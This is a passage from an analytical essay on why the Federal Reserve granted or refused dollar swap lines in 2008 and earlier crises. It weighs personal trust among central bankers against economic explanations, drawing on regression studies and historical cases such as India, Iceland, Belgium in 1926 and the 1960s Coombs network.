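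Sahasrabuddhe doubts that the gap was so wide. In *Drawing the line*, she points out that India's economy was worth over $1 trillion, like those of Mexico and Brazil, and that American banks had more money at stake in India than in Brazil. Brazil, Mexico and Korea also had higher inflation than several of the countries the Fed refused, which is hard to reconcile with Sheets's praise of their policies.

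The Fed's stated criteria are so numerous that they could justify either granting or refusing India a swap line, depending on which ones are stressed. A 2011 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, found that the Fed had considered a country's economic and financial weight, record of economic management, trade with the United States, reserves and need for dollars, as well as American banks' exposure to the country and whether it was a global financial centre.

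On the personal explanation, India was unlucky in its timing. Duvvuri Subbarao became governor of the Reserve Bank of India on 5 September 2008, ten days before Lehman Brothers failed. He had been finance secretary and was new to central banking. BloombergQuint's *The Global Financial Crisis, A New Governor And His Trial By Fire* recounts from his memoir that he had been looking forward to a series of meetings to introduce him to the work. At the book's launch in Singapore, he admitted to having been a "greenhorn" (Rediff 2016). When the FOMC discussed India, he had been in office for less than eight weeks and could hardly have built the kind of relationship with Bernanke or Sheets that Ortiz had.

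Several central bankers told Sahasrabuddhe that this hurt India. A former governor from a third country said that relations between Subbarao and the Fed lacked familiarity, though they weren't hostile. An American central banker said more generally that it is hard to negotiate with someone you don't know. Others thought that Subbarao's background in government kept him outside the inner circle. Paul Tucker of the Bank of England exclaimed, "But India will be a power!" when he learned of the refusal.

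Most of the people who drew this connection didn't make the decision to refuse India. In the 2022 working paper, Sahasrabuddhe notes that neither Subbarao nor Bernanke said the lack of a close relationship had counted against India. Tucker's reaction suggests that he thought the refusal was short-sighted, but it isn't evidence of why India was refused. A government career can't have been much of a barrier in itself, since Trichet had one too.

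Sahasrabuddhe has also proposed a political explanation. In the 2019 article she argued that the Fed favoured countries that let capital move freely across their borders, and that among emerging economies it chose those that had gained influence in international bodies such as the G20 and supported the existing American-led system. Bernanke's conversation with Rice lends this some support. In the later work she relies on much of the same FOMC debate but attributes the choice largely to trust between central bankers.

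Both explanations could be partly right. India differed from Mexico in its financial integration, its ties to Washington and its governor's acquaintance with the Fed, so we can't tell from one refusal which of these mattered. We also don't know how the Fed would have answered Subbarao's predecessor, Y. V. Reddy.

Still, of all the refusals, personal ties could most plausibly have changed India's. Sheets already thought it the next-best candidate, and a governor he knew well might have persuaded him that India's banks were more exposed to the dollar shortage than they looked. Varma similarly argued that India's reserves, like Korea's, were less ample than they seemed once one counted what its banks and companies owed. But a friend at the Fed would have had to overcome the advice of both the Treasury and the State Department to stop at four, as well as the views of several FOMC members who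 would have preferred fewer.

Without the line, the Reserve Bank of India set up its own facility to swap rupees for dollars with Indian banks, and the country recovered sooner than most emerging economies. This is consistent with Sheets's judgment that India was less exposed, though it doesn't prove that the Fed was right.

*Bankers' Trust* also describes a 2008 dollar swap between the Bank of Japan and the Reserve Bank of India, and credits it to the trust between Subbarao and his friend Masaaki Shirakawa, who told Sahasrabuddhe, "I like him, and he's extremely intelligent." The two men did get on well, but the book gives only the year of the agreement, and Subbarao did not become governor until September. If the central banks agreed to the swap before then, the credit belongs to Reddy, whom Shirakawa also knew and liked, or to the generally good relations between the two countries.

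Japan also had dollar swaps with Indonesia and South Korea, so it may simply have had a policy of supporting Asian economies. The Bank of Japan can't create dollars, so its swap could give India some extra reserves but was no substitute for a line with the Fed.

### Iceland: distrust and arithmetic

Iceland asked for a line of $1–2 billion. At the October meeting, Sheets explained why the staff recommended against it. The line would have equaled 5–10% of Iceland's annual output, but the country's banks owed roughly $170 billion, more than eight times that output. It would have covered about 1% of their debts. Sheets said that lenders had lost confidence in the banks themselves and that so small a sum would do little to restore it.

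The Fed could in theory have offered more, but a line covering even a tenth of the banks' debts would have been $17 billion, about ten months of Iceland's economic output. The Fed would have held Icelandic krónur as security, and their value would have collapsed along with the banks.

Davíð Oddsson, the governor who made the requests, had been Iceland's longest-serving prime minister and then its foreign minister before he took over the central bank in 2005. *Bankers' Trust* quotes him telling Geithner that "the perception of strong allies" was important, in effect asking the Fed to lend Iceland its reputation. The Fed's swap lines of 24 September covered Denmark, Norway and Sweden but not Iceland. Oddsson wrote again to ask Geithner to reconsider, and Geithner again declined.

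By then Oddsson had lost the confidence of several European central bankers. An Icelandic official told Sahasrabuddhe that Mervyn King had refused to help because he didn't trust Oddsson. At the IMF's spring meetings in 2008, King wanted to know exactly how Iceland would use a swap, and he worried that its banks were about to collapse. He would act only with the other G10 central banks, and he planned to raise the matter at a BIS dinner.

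The Scandinavian central banks agreed to lend to Iceland on condition that it reform its banks. Stefan Ingves, the governor of Sweden's central bank, later complained that the Icelanders had delivered "nothing, zero". Trichet called Oddsson in a fury when he learned that Icelandic banks had been quietly funding themselves through the ECB. Geithner discussed Iceland with his European counterparts during the summer and reportedly doubted that a swap would work.

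These stories support the idea that central bankers talk to one another about whom they can trust. They also show that contact can count against an applicant. Oddsson's counterparts knew him well enough to discuss him with one another, and what they heard made each of them more cautious. Subbarao, by contrast, seems to have suffered at most from being unfamiliar.

Much of this account comes from Icelandic officials who spoke anonymously and may have had reasons to blame Oddsson, whose record had set off protests across the country. Even if the account is accurate, the distrust of Oddsson is hard to separate from the state of the banks. A well-regarded governor would have faced the same questions, because King asked how Iceland would use the money out of fear of a banking collapse, and Ingves objected to a broken promise to reform the banks.

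Sahasrabuddhe argues that Iceland was more important than its size suggests. Together, its bank failures would have been the third-largest bankruptcy in American history, behind Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual, and several large European and American banks had lent it a great deal. This is a fair argument for helping Iceland somehow, but it doesn't address Sheets's point that the line Iceland had asked for was too small to save the banks.

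She also contrasts Iceland with New Zealand, which got a line despite its small economy and weak banking ties with the United States. New Zealand's line shows that the Fed's standards were looser for rich countries. But nobody at the October meeting suggested that New Zealand's banks had debts many times larger than its economy, or mentioned its governor's friendships.

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and on 24 October its government signed an agreement with the IMF. Ingves then let Iceland draw on its Swedish swap line. He no longer had to rely on Oddsson's word, because the IMF was now monitoring whether Iceland kept its promises. Nothing in the account suggests that he had come to trust Oddsson.

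## Statistical studies of who received a line and what the lines did

To see whether the pattern found in a handful of countries holds more widely, several researchers have compared every country for which they could find figures, whether or not it had asked the Fed for help. Their clearest result is that the Fed gave swap lines to places where American banks had lent a lot of money. The three main studies do not measure personal ties, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether ties mattered, by showing how much of the Fed's choice other factors can explain.

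### Where American banks had lent the most

All three studies use probit regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives each country a score, which is a constant plus each predictor multiplied by its weight, and uses the bell curve to convert the score into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a line, −1 means 16%, and −2 means about 2%. A computer picks the constant and weights that make the actual outcomes as likely as possible.

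Aizenman and Pasricha (2009), in *Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis*, applied this method to 27 emerging markets, of which only Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore had lines. They tried four predictors: a country's share of American banks' foreign claims at the end of 2007, its share of American goods trade, its openness to foreign capital, and the years it had spent in default since 1800 or independence. The four recipients held on average 3.4% of the American banks' foreign claims, and the other countries 0.7%. Using that predictor alone, the equation is

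score = −2.96 + 116.9 × (share of American banks' foreign claims)

A country with a 0.7% share scores −2.14 and has less than a 2% chance of a line. India, with a share of about 3%, scores 0.55 and has a chance of about 71%. If a chance above 50% counts as a prediction that the country gets a line, the equation classifies 24 of the 27 countries correctly. It misses two of the four recipients and wrongly predicts one line, which must be India's because no other country without a line had as large a share.

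Being right for 24 of the 27 countries is only one better than predicting that nobody would get a line, which would be right for 23. The regressions that use only openness or only past defaults score above 80% without predicting a single line. But exposure separates the countries far better than any of the other three predictors does on its own. The American banks had made these loans at least ten months before the Fed chose the four countries, so the lines can't have caused the lending.

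The paper's most striking result, an equation that correctly classifies every country, is also its weakest. The equation uses all four predictors and the 21 countries with complete data. The weight on exposure jumps from 117 to 3,969, and the constant, estimated at −215, has a standard error of 30,314. When predictors completely separate recipients from non-recipients, larger weights always improve the fit, so the computer stops at an arbitrary large number. With four predictors and so few recipients, such a separation can easily arise by chance. Aizenman and Pasricha conclude that a solid credit history helped countries get lines, but the recipients had spent an average of 17.5 years in default and the others 18.

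The result about American banks holds in a larger sample. Broz (2014), in *The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System*, compared 149 countries, counting the euro area as one, and included all fourteen lines. American banks' exposure remained a significant predictor of receiving a line when he added controls for the Fed's stated criteria. In a version limited to 33 countries with data on dollar shortages, he calculated that the chance of receiving a line was 13% where American banks had claims of $1 billion and 57% where they had claims of $41 billion.

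The results for the control variables partly support the Fed's account of its criteria. Countries with low inflation over the previous decade were more likely to get lines, which fits the Fed's claim that it looked for sound economic management. Trade with the United States made no detectable difference, although the Fed had listed it as a criterion. A country's dollar shortage was a significant predictor in one version of the equation but not in another.

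The political scientist Daniel McDowell had reached a similar view in 2012 without using regressions. As Sahasrabuddhe summarises his study, the Fed lent abroad defensively, because crises and defaults in other countries threatened American banks that had lent there. Broz puts more weight on what the banks wanted. A few large institutions held 93% of all American banks' foreign claims, and they stood to gain if the Fed supplied dollars to the countries that owed them money. The regressions can't show whether the Fed was looking after those banks or protecting the American economy from their failure.

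Aizenman and Pasricha also use a simple model to explain why a lender would help countries where its own investors are exposed. The investors have put money into long-term projects abroad through foreign banks, and bad news makes them want it back early. Under one set of the paper's parameters, the projects would normally pay $133 for every $100 the banks owe, but only $67 if output halved. If investors learn that there is a 60% chance of this happening, the expected payoff falls to $93. This is less than the debt, so the investors run and the banks must sell the projects at a loss.

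If the investors' home country lends the dollars instead, the projects can continue. The home country has a 60% chance of losing $33, an expected loss of $20. Self-interest alone therefore justifies the loan if a forced sale would cost the investors more than 20% of their money. The recipient also gains, since it keeps whatever the projects earn beyond the debt. This result doesn't depend on personal ties, but the model leaves out the risk that a borrower who could repay chooses not to, which personal trust is supposed to reduce.

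### Financial openness, and what exposure misses

American banks' exposure doesn't explain every swap line. Sahasrabuddhe points out in her 2019 article that these banks had much less exposure to Switzerland, Scandinavia and New Zealand than to the other places that got lines. For Switzerland at least, this reflects the limits of the measure more than the Fed's motives. Swiss banks had to keep borrowing dollars, and figures on American banks' lending to Switzerland capture only part of that need.

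She tested financial openness instead, using an index that runs from 0 for a country closed to foreign capital to 1 for one that is fully open. Her first equation, for 154 countries, is

score = −2.68 + 1.93 × openness

India's openness was 0.164, which gives it about a 1% chance of receiving a line. Brazil's was 0.653, which gives it an 8% chance, and even a fully open country has only a 23% chance. Openness was still a significant predictor when the model included inflation and a combined measure of a country's economic weight. But an 8% chance does little to explain why Brazil got a line. Openness better explains why closed countries did not get one, though many of them may never have asked.

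| Study | Countries | Lines | Main predictor | Variation it explains by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aizenman and Pasricha | 27 | 4 | American banks' claims on the country | 64% |
| Broz | 149 | 14 | American banks' claims on the country | 59% |
| Sahasrabuddhe | 154 | 14 | openness to foreign capital | 18% |

The last column gives the pseudo R-squared, which compares the equation's fit with that of assigning every country the same chance. In all three cases, the equation leaves a lot unexplained. The remainder can't be attributed to personal ties alone, because it also includes luck, poor data and other unmeasured factors.

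### Why the regressions can't isolate personal ties

Cassetta (2022) notes that the literature had concentrated on economic determinants, as had the Fed's own criteria. Researchers could try to measure personal ties directly, using records of shared universities, meetings attended in Basel and years in office. But Sahasrabuddhe, who has done the most to argue for the role of personal trust, doesn't think trust can be measured.

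Even with a good measure of personal ties, the possible causes would be hard to separate because they are correlated. In Sahasrabuddhe's data, American banks' exposure to a country has a correlation of 0.82 with the country's share of world output and 0.61 with its trade with the United States, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Attendance in Basel would very likely be correlated with these factors too. American banks lent heavily in the large financial centres, and that lending also gave Fed officials ordinary reasons to talk to the authorities there.

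When predictors overlap this much, a regression can divide their shared effect between them in odd ways, and this may have happened in Broz's equations. In his estimates, countries with a larger share of the world's bank deposits and similar assets were less likely to get a line, the opposite of what the Fed said it wanted. Broz suggests that these countries may have had less need to ask, or that the Fed may have been less willing to help them. Exposure and output may also have already accounted for the benefit of size, leaving the third measure of size with a negative coefficient.

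The missing list of applicants also makes it hard to interpret Broz's finding that countries with large reserves were less likely to have lines. He acknowledges that he can't tell whether the Fed turned them down or they never applied. Personal ties could easily have affected who applied. A governor with a friend at the Fed could find out whether a request would succeed before making one, while a governor without such a friend might be refused or might not bother to ask.

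The Fed sometimes prompted the requests itself. According to a study by Hyoung-kyu Chey that Sahasrabuddhe cites, the Fed turned down Korea's approaches throughout September 2008, then asked the Bank of Korea to submit a request and approved it almost immediately. This case is hard to classify in a regression because Korea was both refused and invited within two months, and nothing suggests that its governor's personal ties to other central bankers grew closer in between.

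The most promising way to separate the effect of personal ties from that of size is to follow the same country through a change of governor, since its personal connections change while its banks stay much the same. The 2008 panic provides only one decision for most countries, which isn't enough, but later crises have added more. *Cherry-Picking in Central Bank Currency Swaps* (Goda, Mühlich and colleagues, 2024) examines who had access to swaps, using repeated observations of 194 countries. It focuses on the bias towards richer countries, but researchers could add governors' careers to data of this kind. It would still be difficult to learn much about the Fed in particular, because it has given lines to so few central banks.

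### A calculation with ten countries

The following calculation only illustrates how little a small sample can support. It uses the four emerging economies that got lines and the six refused applicants that remain on Sahasrabuddhe's list after leaving out Iceland, which was a rich country: Chile, the Dominican Republic, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey.

Suppose that someone classifies the governors by whether they had close ties to the Fed, and that exactly the four recipients turn out to have them. If ties had nothing to do with the outcome, how often would chance produce so neat a match? There are 210 ways to choose four countries out of ten, and only one of them picks the four recipients:

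1 ÷ 210 = about 0.005

That is well below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant. Now suppose that a second researcher reads the same interviews and changes two classifications. She decides that one recipient's governor had no real ties after all and that one refused governor did. Three of the four countries with ties now have lines. There are four ways to choose three recipients and six ways to choose one refused country, which makes 24 combinations, and we must add the single perfect match because it would be even stronger evidence:

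(24 + 1) ÷ 210 = about 0.12

With both changes, the result is no longer significant. It would have remained significant if the second researcher had changed only the recipient (p = 0.03) or only the refused country (p = 0.02).

The evidence on these ten countries is much less tidy than the perfect match. Nobody has described close ties between the Fed and the governors of Korea or Singapore. If we count only Mexico and, generously, Brazil as having ties, the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this favourable to the personal explanation is 6/45, or 0.13. Indonesian officials had some access to Geithner and Bernanke, and counting Indonesia too raises the probability to 40/120, or 0.33.

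None of this shows that ties were unimportant, because ten countries would usually be too few to detect a real effect of moderate size. The people classifying the ties also know which countries got lines, so they may look harder for friendships with Mexico's central bankers than with Peru's. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the Fed chose at random among equal candidates. Mexico's economy was many times the size of the Dominican Republic's, and size alone would produce some apparent link between ties and lines.

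### The cost of dollars obtained through euros

Faster negotiations mattered only if the swap lines worked. Researchers usually judge this by what a European bank paid to borrow euros and swap them for dollars in the private market.

Let S be today's price of a euro in dollars, F the price agreed today for exchanging the currencies back at the end of the loan, and i the interest rate on euros for that period. To get one dollar, the bank borrows 1/S euros and sells them. At the end it owes (1 + i)/S euros, which it has arranged to buy at the price F. In dollars, it therefore repays

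(F/S)(1 + i)

If the bank could borrow dollars directly at the rate r, it would repay 1 + r. The gap between the two is

(F/S)(1 + i) − (1 + r)

In calm markets the gap is close to zero, because anyone with spare dollars can profit from a positive gap by lending them through a swap. Economists call this relationship covered interest parity.

Suppose that a euro costs $1.45 and that interest over three months is 1% on euros and 0.75% on dollars. The gap is zero if F is about $1.4464. When many banks are short of dollars, they want to sell euros now and buy them back later, which pushes F up. If F rises to $1.4536, the bank repays about $1.0125 for each dollar instead of $1.0075. This rise of less than one cent makes its dollars two percentage points a year more expensive, which adds $50 million every three months to the cost of borrowing $10 billion.

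A large enough swap line should put a ceiling on this cost. From October 2008, the largest central banks could lend dollars without limit, so a bank with acceptable collateral had little reason to pay much more in the market than its central bank charged. The earlier, capped lines couldn't set such a ceiling, because a bank that missed out in an auction still had to pay whatever private lenders asked. Even the unlimited lines set only a soft ceiling, since some banks lacked collateral and stigma deterred others from borrowing.

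The gap between the direct dollar rate and the rate through euros can understate strain. The direct rate had also risen steeply by late September 2008. If both rates rise together, the gap can stay small while dollars become very expensive by either route. A swap line could then do a lot of good that wouldn't appear in the gap.

Broz writes that by most accounts the lines succeeded in getting dollars abroad and calming markets, citing work by Linda Goldberg, Craig Kennedy and Jason Miu, among others. But Kloks (2025) observes that policymakers still have surprisingly little evidence on how an active line between two central banks affects the prices that commercial banks and their customers pay each other.

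### What happened when the four emerging economies got their lines

The announcement of 29 October 2008 allows a more direct comparison, because some emerging economies got lines that day and others didn't. Aizenman and Pasricha found that by the next day, the four recipients' currencies had risen by about 4% against the dollar on average, while those of the other 23 had fallen by 0.15%, a statistically significant difference.

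Most of the average gain comes from Korea. The won rose by 10.85%, the Mexican peso by 2.64%, the Singapore dollar by 1.37% and the Brazilian real by 1.12%. Without Korea, the average gain is only 1.7%. Malaysia's currency rose by as much as Singapore's, and Taiwan's by more than Brazil's, although neither Malaysia nor Taiwan got a line. The news evidently mattered a lot to investors in Korea, which badly needed dollars, and perhaps somewhat to those in Mexico, but it is hard to see any effect in Singapore or Brazil.

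The gains did not last either, and all four currencies later fell below their pre-announcement levels, reaching their lowest points of the year in late November and early December. Aizenman and Pasricha note that the currencies might have fallen further without the lines, since the Fed had chosen countries with especially close links to the United States.

They also looked at the price of insuring a government's debt against default (its credit default swap spread), which the lines seem not to have affected. By the day after the Fed's announcement, the price had fallen by 19.5% for Brazil, Korea and Mexico (there were no data for Singapore) and by 15.8% for countries without lines, a difference well within the range expected by chance. In 20 of the 25 countries with data, the price had already passed its yearly peak before the announcement.

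Over a longer period the two groups are almost the same. The table shows the average yearly cost of insuring $10,000 of government debt, excluding Argentina and Pakistan, where the cost was extremely high.

| | 84 days before | 84 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with lines | $216 | $338 |
| Countries without lines | $213 | $340 |

The lines may have been too small to show up in these prices. Aizenman and Pasricha estimated that, in the years before Lehman failed, extra reserves worth 1% of a country's annual output lowered the yearly cost of insuring $10,000 of its debt by about 64 cents. A $30 billion line was worth about 3% of annual output in Mexico or Korea, and less in Brazil. If investors had treated it like extra reserves, the cost would have fallen by about $2 at most, far too little to notice in a month when it moved by hundreds of dollars.

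Some of the lines could have worked only through reassurance. Broz's records show that Brazil, Singapore, Canada and New Zealand never drew on theirs, and that Mexico's largest draw, of $3.2 billion, came only in April 2009.

Comparisons of this kind may understate the benefit if the lines also helped countries without them. The IMF announced its new loan facility on the same day, and investors may have taken the two measures together as a sign that no large emerging economy would run out of dollars. Bahaj, Fuchs and Reis (2025) map the agreements among central banks since 2000 and show that banks in a country with no Fed agreement can get dollars through another central bank that has access. They find that such connections reduce the most extreme gaps between the direct and indirect cost of dollars. Other countries' lines may therefore have partly protected some of the countries without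 lines in 2008.

### What the delay in 2007 cost

The ECB waited eleven weeks between the September plan and its first line. One can put a rough figure on the direct cost. Suppose that European banks would have borrowed the full $20 billion throughout that period, and that the line would have saved them one percentage point a year compared with what they paid elsewhere:

$20 billion × 0.01 × 77/360 = about $43 million

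Both assumptions are generous. The ECB might not have drawn at all for much of the autumn, when markets were calm, and dollar lending was under less strain than it was later. $43 million was trivial for banks that owed more than a trillion dollars.

With $500 billion outstanding, as at the end of October 2008, and the same saving of one percentage point, a week's delay would have cost the banks about $97 million, more than twice as much as the whole eleven weeks in 2007. Any days saved by acquaintance among governors would therefore have mattered most in autumn 2008.

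Neither figure includes the larger harm a delay might do by forcing banks to sell assets cheaply or causing one to fail. An early line might also have lowered rates for banks that never borrowed from it, by convincing lenders that those banks could get dollars from their central bank if needed. Nobody can observe what European banks would have paid for dollars that October if the ECB had been lending them.

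Prices after the first loans in December don't show the lines' effect either. The ECB's auctions began in the same week as the Fed's domestic auctions, and the pressure to hold cash over the new year passed within a fortnight. If borrowing became cheaper in January, any of the three could have been responsible. The two lines were also small, at $24 billion, compared with roughly $800 billion European banks had been raising through foreign exchange swaps. Opening them in September would probably not have changed the course of the crisis, though it would have given the central banks eleven more weeks of practice before Lehman failed.

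## Earlier crises: the 1920s, 1931, the 1960s and September 2001

Central banks had often lent to one another in emergencies before 2007. Both the governors and the rules on what a central bank could lend changed between those emergencies. If personal ties drive cooperation, it should have improved or worsened when particular people took office or left, even where rules and national interests stayed the same.

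### Strong, Norman and the Belgian loan

Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. Most European countries suspended that promise during the First World War and wanted to restore it in the 1920s. To do so, they needed reserves of gold or dollars in case people rushed to convert their money, and they often had to borrow those reserves abroad.

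Benjamin Strong and Montagu Norman arranged many of these loans. Strong ran the New York Fed from 1914 until he died in October 1928, and Norman was governor of the Bank of England from 1920 to 1944. The two banks opened accounts with each other when Strong visited London in 1916. According to *Bankers' Trust*, the two men later spent holidays and some Christmases together and arranged for their mothers to meet. When Britain returned to gold in 1925, the New York Fed agreed to lend the Bank of England up to $200 million in gold if it needed it.

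In the same year Strong arranged a credit for Belgium with Fernand Hautain, the governor of its central bank. Norman and several of Belgium's neighbours were to lend alongside him. Then Strong learned that the Belgian central bank had not secured its independence from the government, and that Hautain had failed to tell him. He withdrew and the loan fell through. Letters quoted in *Bankers' Trust* show that he objected less to the facts than to "the way the situation was being handled". In a very confidential letter, he wrote that he did not trust Hautain, who had broken a promise to keep the Fed informed.

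Louis Franck replaced Hautain as governor in October 1926. Norman was delighted with him and told Strong that Franck was a gentleman who spoke beautiful English and was "Flemish instead of Latin". Norman vouched for him, and the central banks quickly arranged a credit.

This is probably the best single case for the importance of personal trust, because the outcome changed when the governor did, and the lenders recorded their opinions at the time instead of recalling them ten years later. Sahasrabuddhe concludes that Norman's assessment of Franck had nothing to do with Belgium's economic position.

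But much else had changed in Belgium. During the first attempt, the government tried to hold the franc at about 107 to the pound, and it gave up in March 1926. By October a new government had raised taxes, converted much of its short-term debt into railway shares and repaid a large part of its debt to the central bank. It also accepted a rate of 175 francs to the pound, so the lenders were supporting a currency worth almost 40% less, which was far easier to defend. An October decree required the central bank to hold gold and foreign currency against its notes and deposits. The new exchange rate took effect before the end of that month, so officials must have done most of the work before Franck arrived.

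Hautain's silence also concerned something any lender would want to know, because a government that controls its central bank can order it to print money, which soon drains away the borrowed gold. Strong could have refused on that ground alone. But he and others insisted that they "must be satisfied" with Hautain's successor, so another governor they distrusted might well have held up the loan. It is much harder to believe that Franck's charm could have obtained the loan at 107 francs to the pound.

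Norman's dislikes more clearly affected who took part as a lender. He disliked and distrusted Émile Moreau, the governor of the Bank of France, and did not tell him about the Belgian loan until late. France was Britain's wartime ally and Belgium's neighbour, so national interest hardly explains this. Norman had written in 1921 that central banks should be free of political control, and he often left out governors he thought too close to their governments. But he seems to have applied this principle most readily to people he disliked.

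### 1931: lending without Strong

George Harrison succeeded Strong in New York. By the summer of 1931 Germany and France had new central bank governors as well, so Norman was dealing with different people in all three countries. In May Austria's largest bank, the Credit-Anstalt, announced a loss that started a run. The panic reached Germany, where the Danatbank collapsed in July, and then Britain, which left the gold standard in September.

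Sahasrabuddhe argues in *Bankers' Trust* that rescue attempts failed partly because these men didn't trust one another as their predecessors had. She also thinks Strong's death weakened Norman, who had relied on his support, and exposed the New York Fed to interference from Washington. Harrison had less authority at home than Strong. Between February and May 1929 the Federal Reserve Board turned down ten of his requests to raise New York's interest rate.

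To support the argument about Strong, she points out that economic and political conditions just before the crash of October 1929 were much like those of 1927 and 1928, while the leadership had changed. The comparison holds for 1929, but international lending wasn't tested until 1931. By then the United States was deep in a depression, banks were failing across the country, and any governor would have found it harder to justify lending abroad.

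Like Strong, Harrison lent to foreign central banks. The New York Fed provided a quarter of a $100 million credit to Germany's central bank in June 1931, and in August it lent the Bank of England about $125 million, seven weeks before Britain left the gold standard. Strong's 1925 credit had been larger, but Britain was then returning to the gold standard and had a good chance of staying on it.

Sahasrabuddhe cites Barry Eichengreen's view that Harrison lacked Strong's relationships abroad and that this limited cooperation. Eichengreen's main explanation, however, is that the gold standard had lost its political support. Workers had gained the vote and formed unions, so investors no longer believed that a government would accept high unemployment to protect its currency. They withdrew their money, and a foreign loan mostly financed these withdrawals.

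The gold standard also limited what lenders could do. A central bank had to keep enough gold to honour its own promise, and the Bank of England didn't have the reserves to rescue Austria alone. This excuses Norman more than Harrison, because the United States held a large share of the world's gold. Charles Kindleberger, another historian of the Depression, blamed the failure on the lack of a leader, since Britain could no longer stabilise the system and the United States was not yet willing to. The historian Allan Meltzer thought Strong would not have changed American policy, at least at home, because he had believed in the same theory that led the Fed to restrict credit in a slump.

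War debts and reparations had set the governments against one another, which blocked what cooperation was left. When Austria needed a second loan, the French wanted it to give up a planned customs union with Germany first. Norman, who had no unusual friendship with the Austrians, lent Austria money on his own and without Strong's help, mainly because he feared what would happen if the country collapsed.

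The BIS had opened a year earlier, so central bankers already had a meeting place in Basel. It helped by organising the first Austrian credit, to which about ten central banks also contributed, and by providing a quarter of the German one. But assembling the 100 million schillings for Austria, roughly $14 million, took more than two weeks. The Credit-Anstalt had announced a loss of 140 million schillings, and the Austrian central bank used up the credit within days. The BIS had little money of its own and no influence over the French government.

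The BIS in Basel could also do little for Harrison's friendships. Its first president, Gates McGarrah, had been chairman of the New York Fed, but the Fed itself stayed out of the institution, and its officials began attending the meetings regularly only in 1960. In 1931, central bankers therefore had an institution for cooperation that did not include the most important lender.

Richhild Moessner and William Allen, the reviewer of *Bankers' Trust*, compared the crises of 1931 and 2008 in a 2010 working paper for the BIS. They found that the 1931 crisis was more severe, measured by the fall in short-term international debts and in bank deposits. Yet central banks supplied more money in 2008, because the gold standard no longer constrained them. This comparison suggests that Bernanke could create as many dollars as the ECB wanted without needing gold to back them, a power Harrison lacked regardless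 of either man's friendships.

### Charles Coombs goes to Basel

After the Second World War, governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce. By 1960, foreigners held so many dollars that the promise looked doubtful. The Fed wanted European central banks to keep their dollars instead of asking for gold, and swap lines helped it persuade them. It could borrow francs or marks and use them to buy back dollars that a European central bank would otherwise have converted into gold.

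Charles Coombs, who ran the New York Fed's foreign department, built the network. He first went to Basel in 1960 and became a regular at the monthly meetings. *Bankers’ Trust* describes the hospitality he received from one host after another. Early in 1961 he spent an evening drinking beer by the fire with Johannes Tüngeler of the German central bank, discussing how to stop speculation against the dollar. Days later the Germans proposed that the New York Fed sell marks it didn't yet have, for delivery in ninety days. The German central bank would supply the marks if necessary.

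The Fed's first regular swap line came out of a visit Coombs made in January 1962 to the Paris apartment of Julien-Pierre Koszul of the Bank of France. Coombs was looking for a way for central banks to finance one another, and Koszul told him they could simply swap their currencies for three months. They settled on $50 million, and the arrangement became the model for the Fed's other swap lines. Coombs needed no new law because it resembled the ninety-day transactions that Strong had arranged with the Bank of England in 1925.

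Neither man's superiors were enthusiastic. FOMC members found the idea "very new and radical", and William McChesney Martin, the Fed's chairman, was cautious. In May 1962 Koszul's own governor, Jacques Brunet, wrote to the Bank of England that large swap facilities with no end date were wrong in principle, because they let the United States avoid the IMF. So two officials below the top started something their institutions might not have started otherwise. American interests explain why the Fed wanted help with its gold, but not why that help took the form of swap lines.

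Much of the story comes from Coombs's memoir, which he dedicated to one of these friends, Guido Carli of the Bank of Italy. Coombs had often travelled from New York to Basel and had reason to think the trips mattered, so his account may be biased. The evidence for the Bank of England is better because it comes from letters that its officials wrote to one another and didn't expect Coombs to read.

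### The man who did not yet trust Coombs

Roy Bridge managed the Bank of England's currency operations. When Coombs proposed a swap line in 1961, Bridge told a colleague that he "had not yet come to trust" him. Humphrey Mynors, the deputy governor, wondered why anyone paid attention to "the unrepresentative and evanescent Coombs". Coombs had hoped for up to $300 million, but Bridge eventually went to New York and bargained him down to $50 million.

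Tüngeler and Max Iklé of the Swiss National Bank changed some minds in London by privately assuring the new governor, Lord Cromer, that the New York Fed had never intervened in their currencies without telling them beforehand. Bridge later wrote that he believed the Americans' assurances to be completely honest. As with Norman and Franck, trusted colleagues had vouched for a stranger, though this time for his past conduct rather than his manners.

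The British line of $50 million was the same size as the French, Belgian and Dutch lines, even though Coombs was on excellent terms with Koszul. Distrust may have delayed the British and lost them the chance of a larger line, but it didn't leave them worse off than most of Coombs's friends. Bridge was also wary of offers in general. When Iklé offered him a credit of $310 million over breakfast in Basel in March 1961, he refused that as well, and the Bank of England accepted only later.

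Bridge had reasons that didn't depend on anyone's character. He thought that the scheme would artificially swell Britain's reserves, and he didn't want the Fed using pounds to support the dollar. *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network*, a chapter in Alain Naef's history of the British exchange rate, presents the episode in this way. The Bank of England saw no advantage in the line and agreed as a favour. A British Treasury official told Cromer in March 1962 that the proposal had no merit but might be worth accepting as a symbol of cooperation. (This also means that *Bankers' Trust* must be mistaken in saying that the line had already expired in August 1961.)

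Then the pound got into trouble. The Fed increased the limit tenfold in 1963, and from 1964 the Bank of England borrowed heavily.

| Year | Limit of the British line | Drawn during the year | Outstanding at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1963 | $500 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | $750 million | $1,370 million | $200 million |
| 1965 | $750 million | $1,765 million | $475 million |
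| 1966 | $1,350 million | $625 million | $350 million |
| 1967 | $1,500 million | $1,650 million | $1,050 million |
| 1968 | $2,000 million | $2,045 million | $1,150 million |

The limit on the Bank of England's swap line with the Fed grew fortyfold in six years. Britain needed dollars, and the Americans feared that if the pound fell, investors would sell dollars next. Bridge and Coombs kept dealing with each other during those years, and Bridge may have come to like Coombs, but that can't explain so large an increase. The Bank of England had been very reluctant to join the swap network, yet it accounted for well over half of all the Fed's swaps between 1962 and 1971.

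Naef's records of telephone calls suggest that trust followed the lending. In the 1950s the Bank of England had avoided telling the Fed much about its operations. By December 1964 it was giving the New York Fed orders for up to £15 million, more than twice its average daily intervention that year, with considerable freedom in carrying them out. It also told the Americans which official to ring at home if the pound moved sharply. If trust usually develops because people have to work together every day, as it seems to have done here, then finding it among central bankers who cooperate doesn't show that it made them cooperate.

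### A change of governor in London

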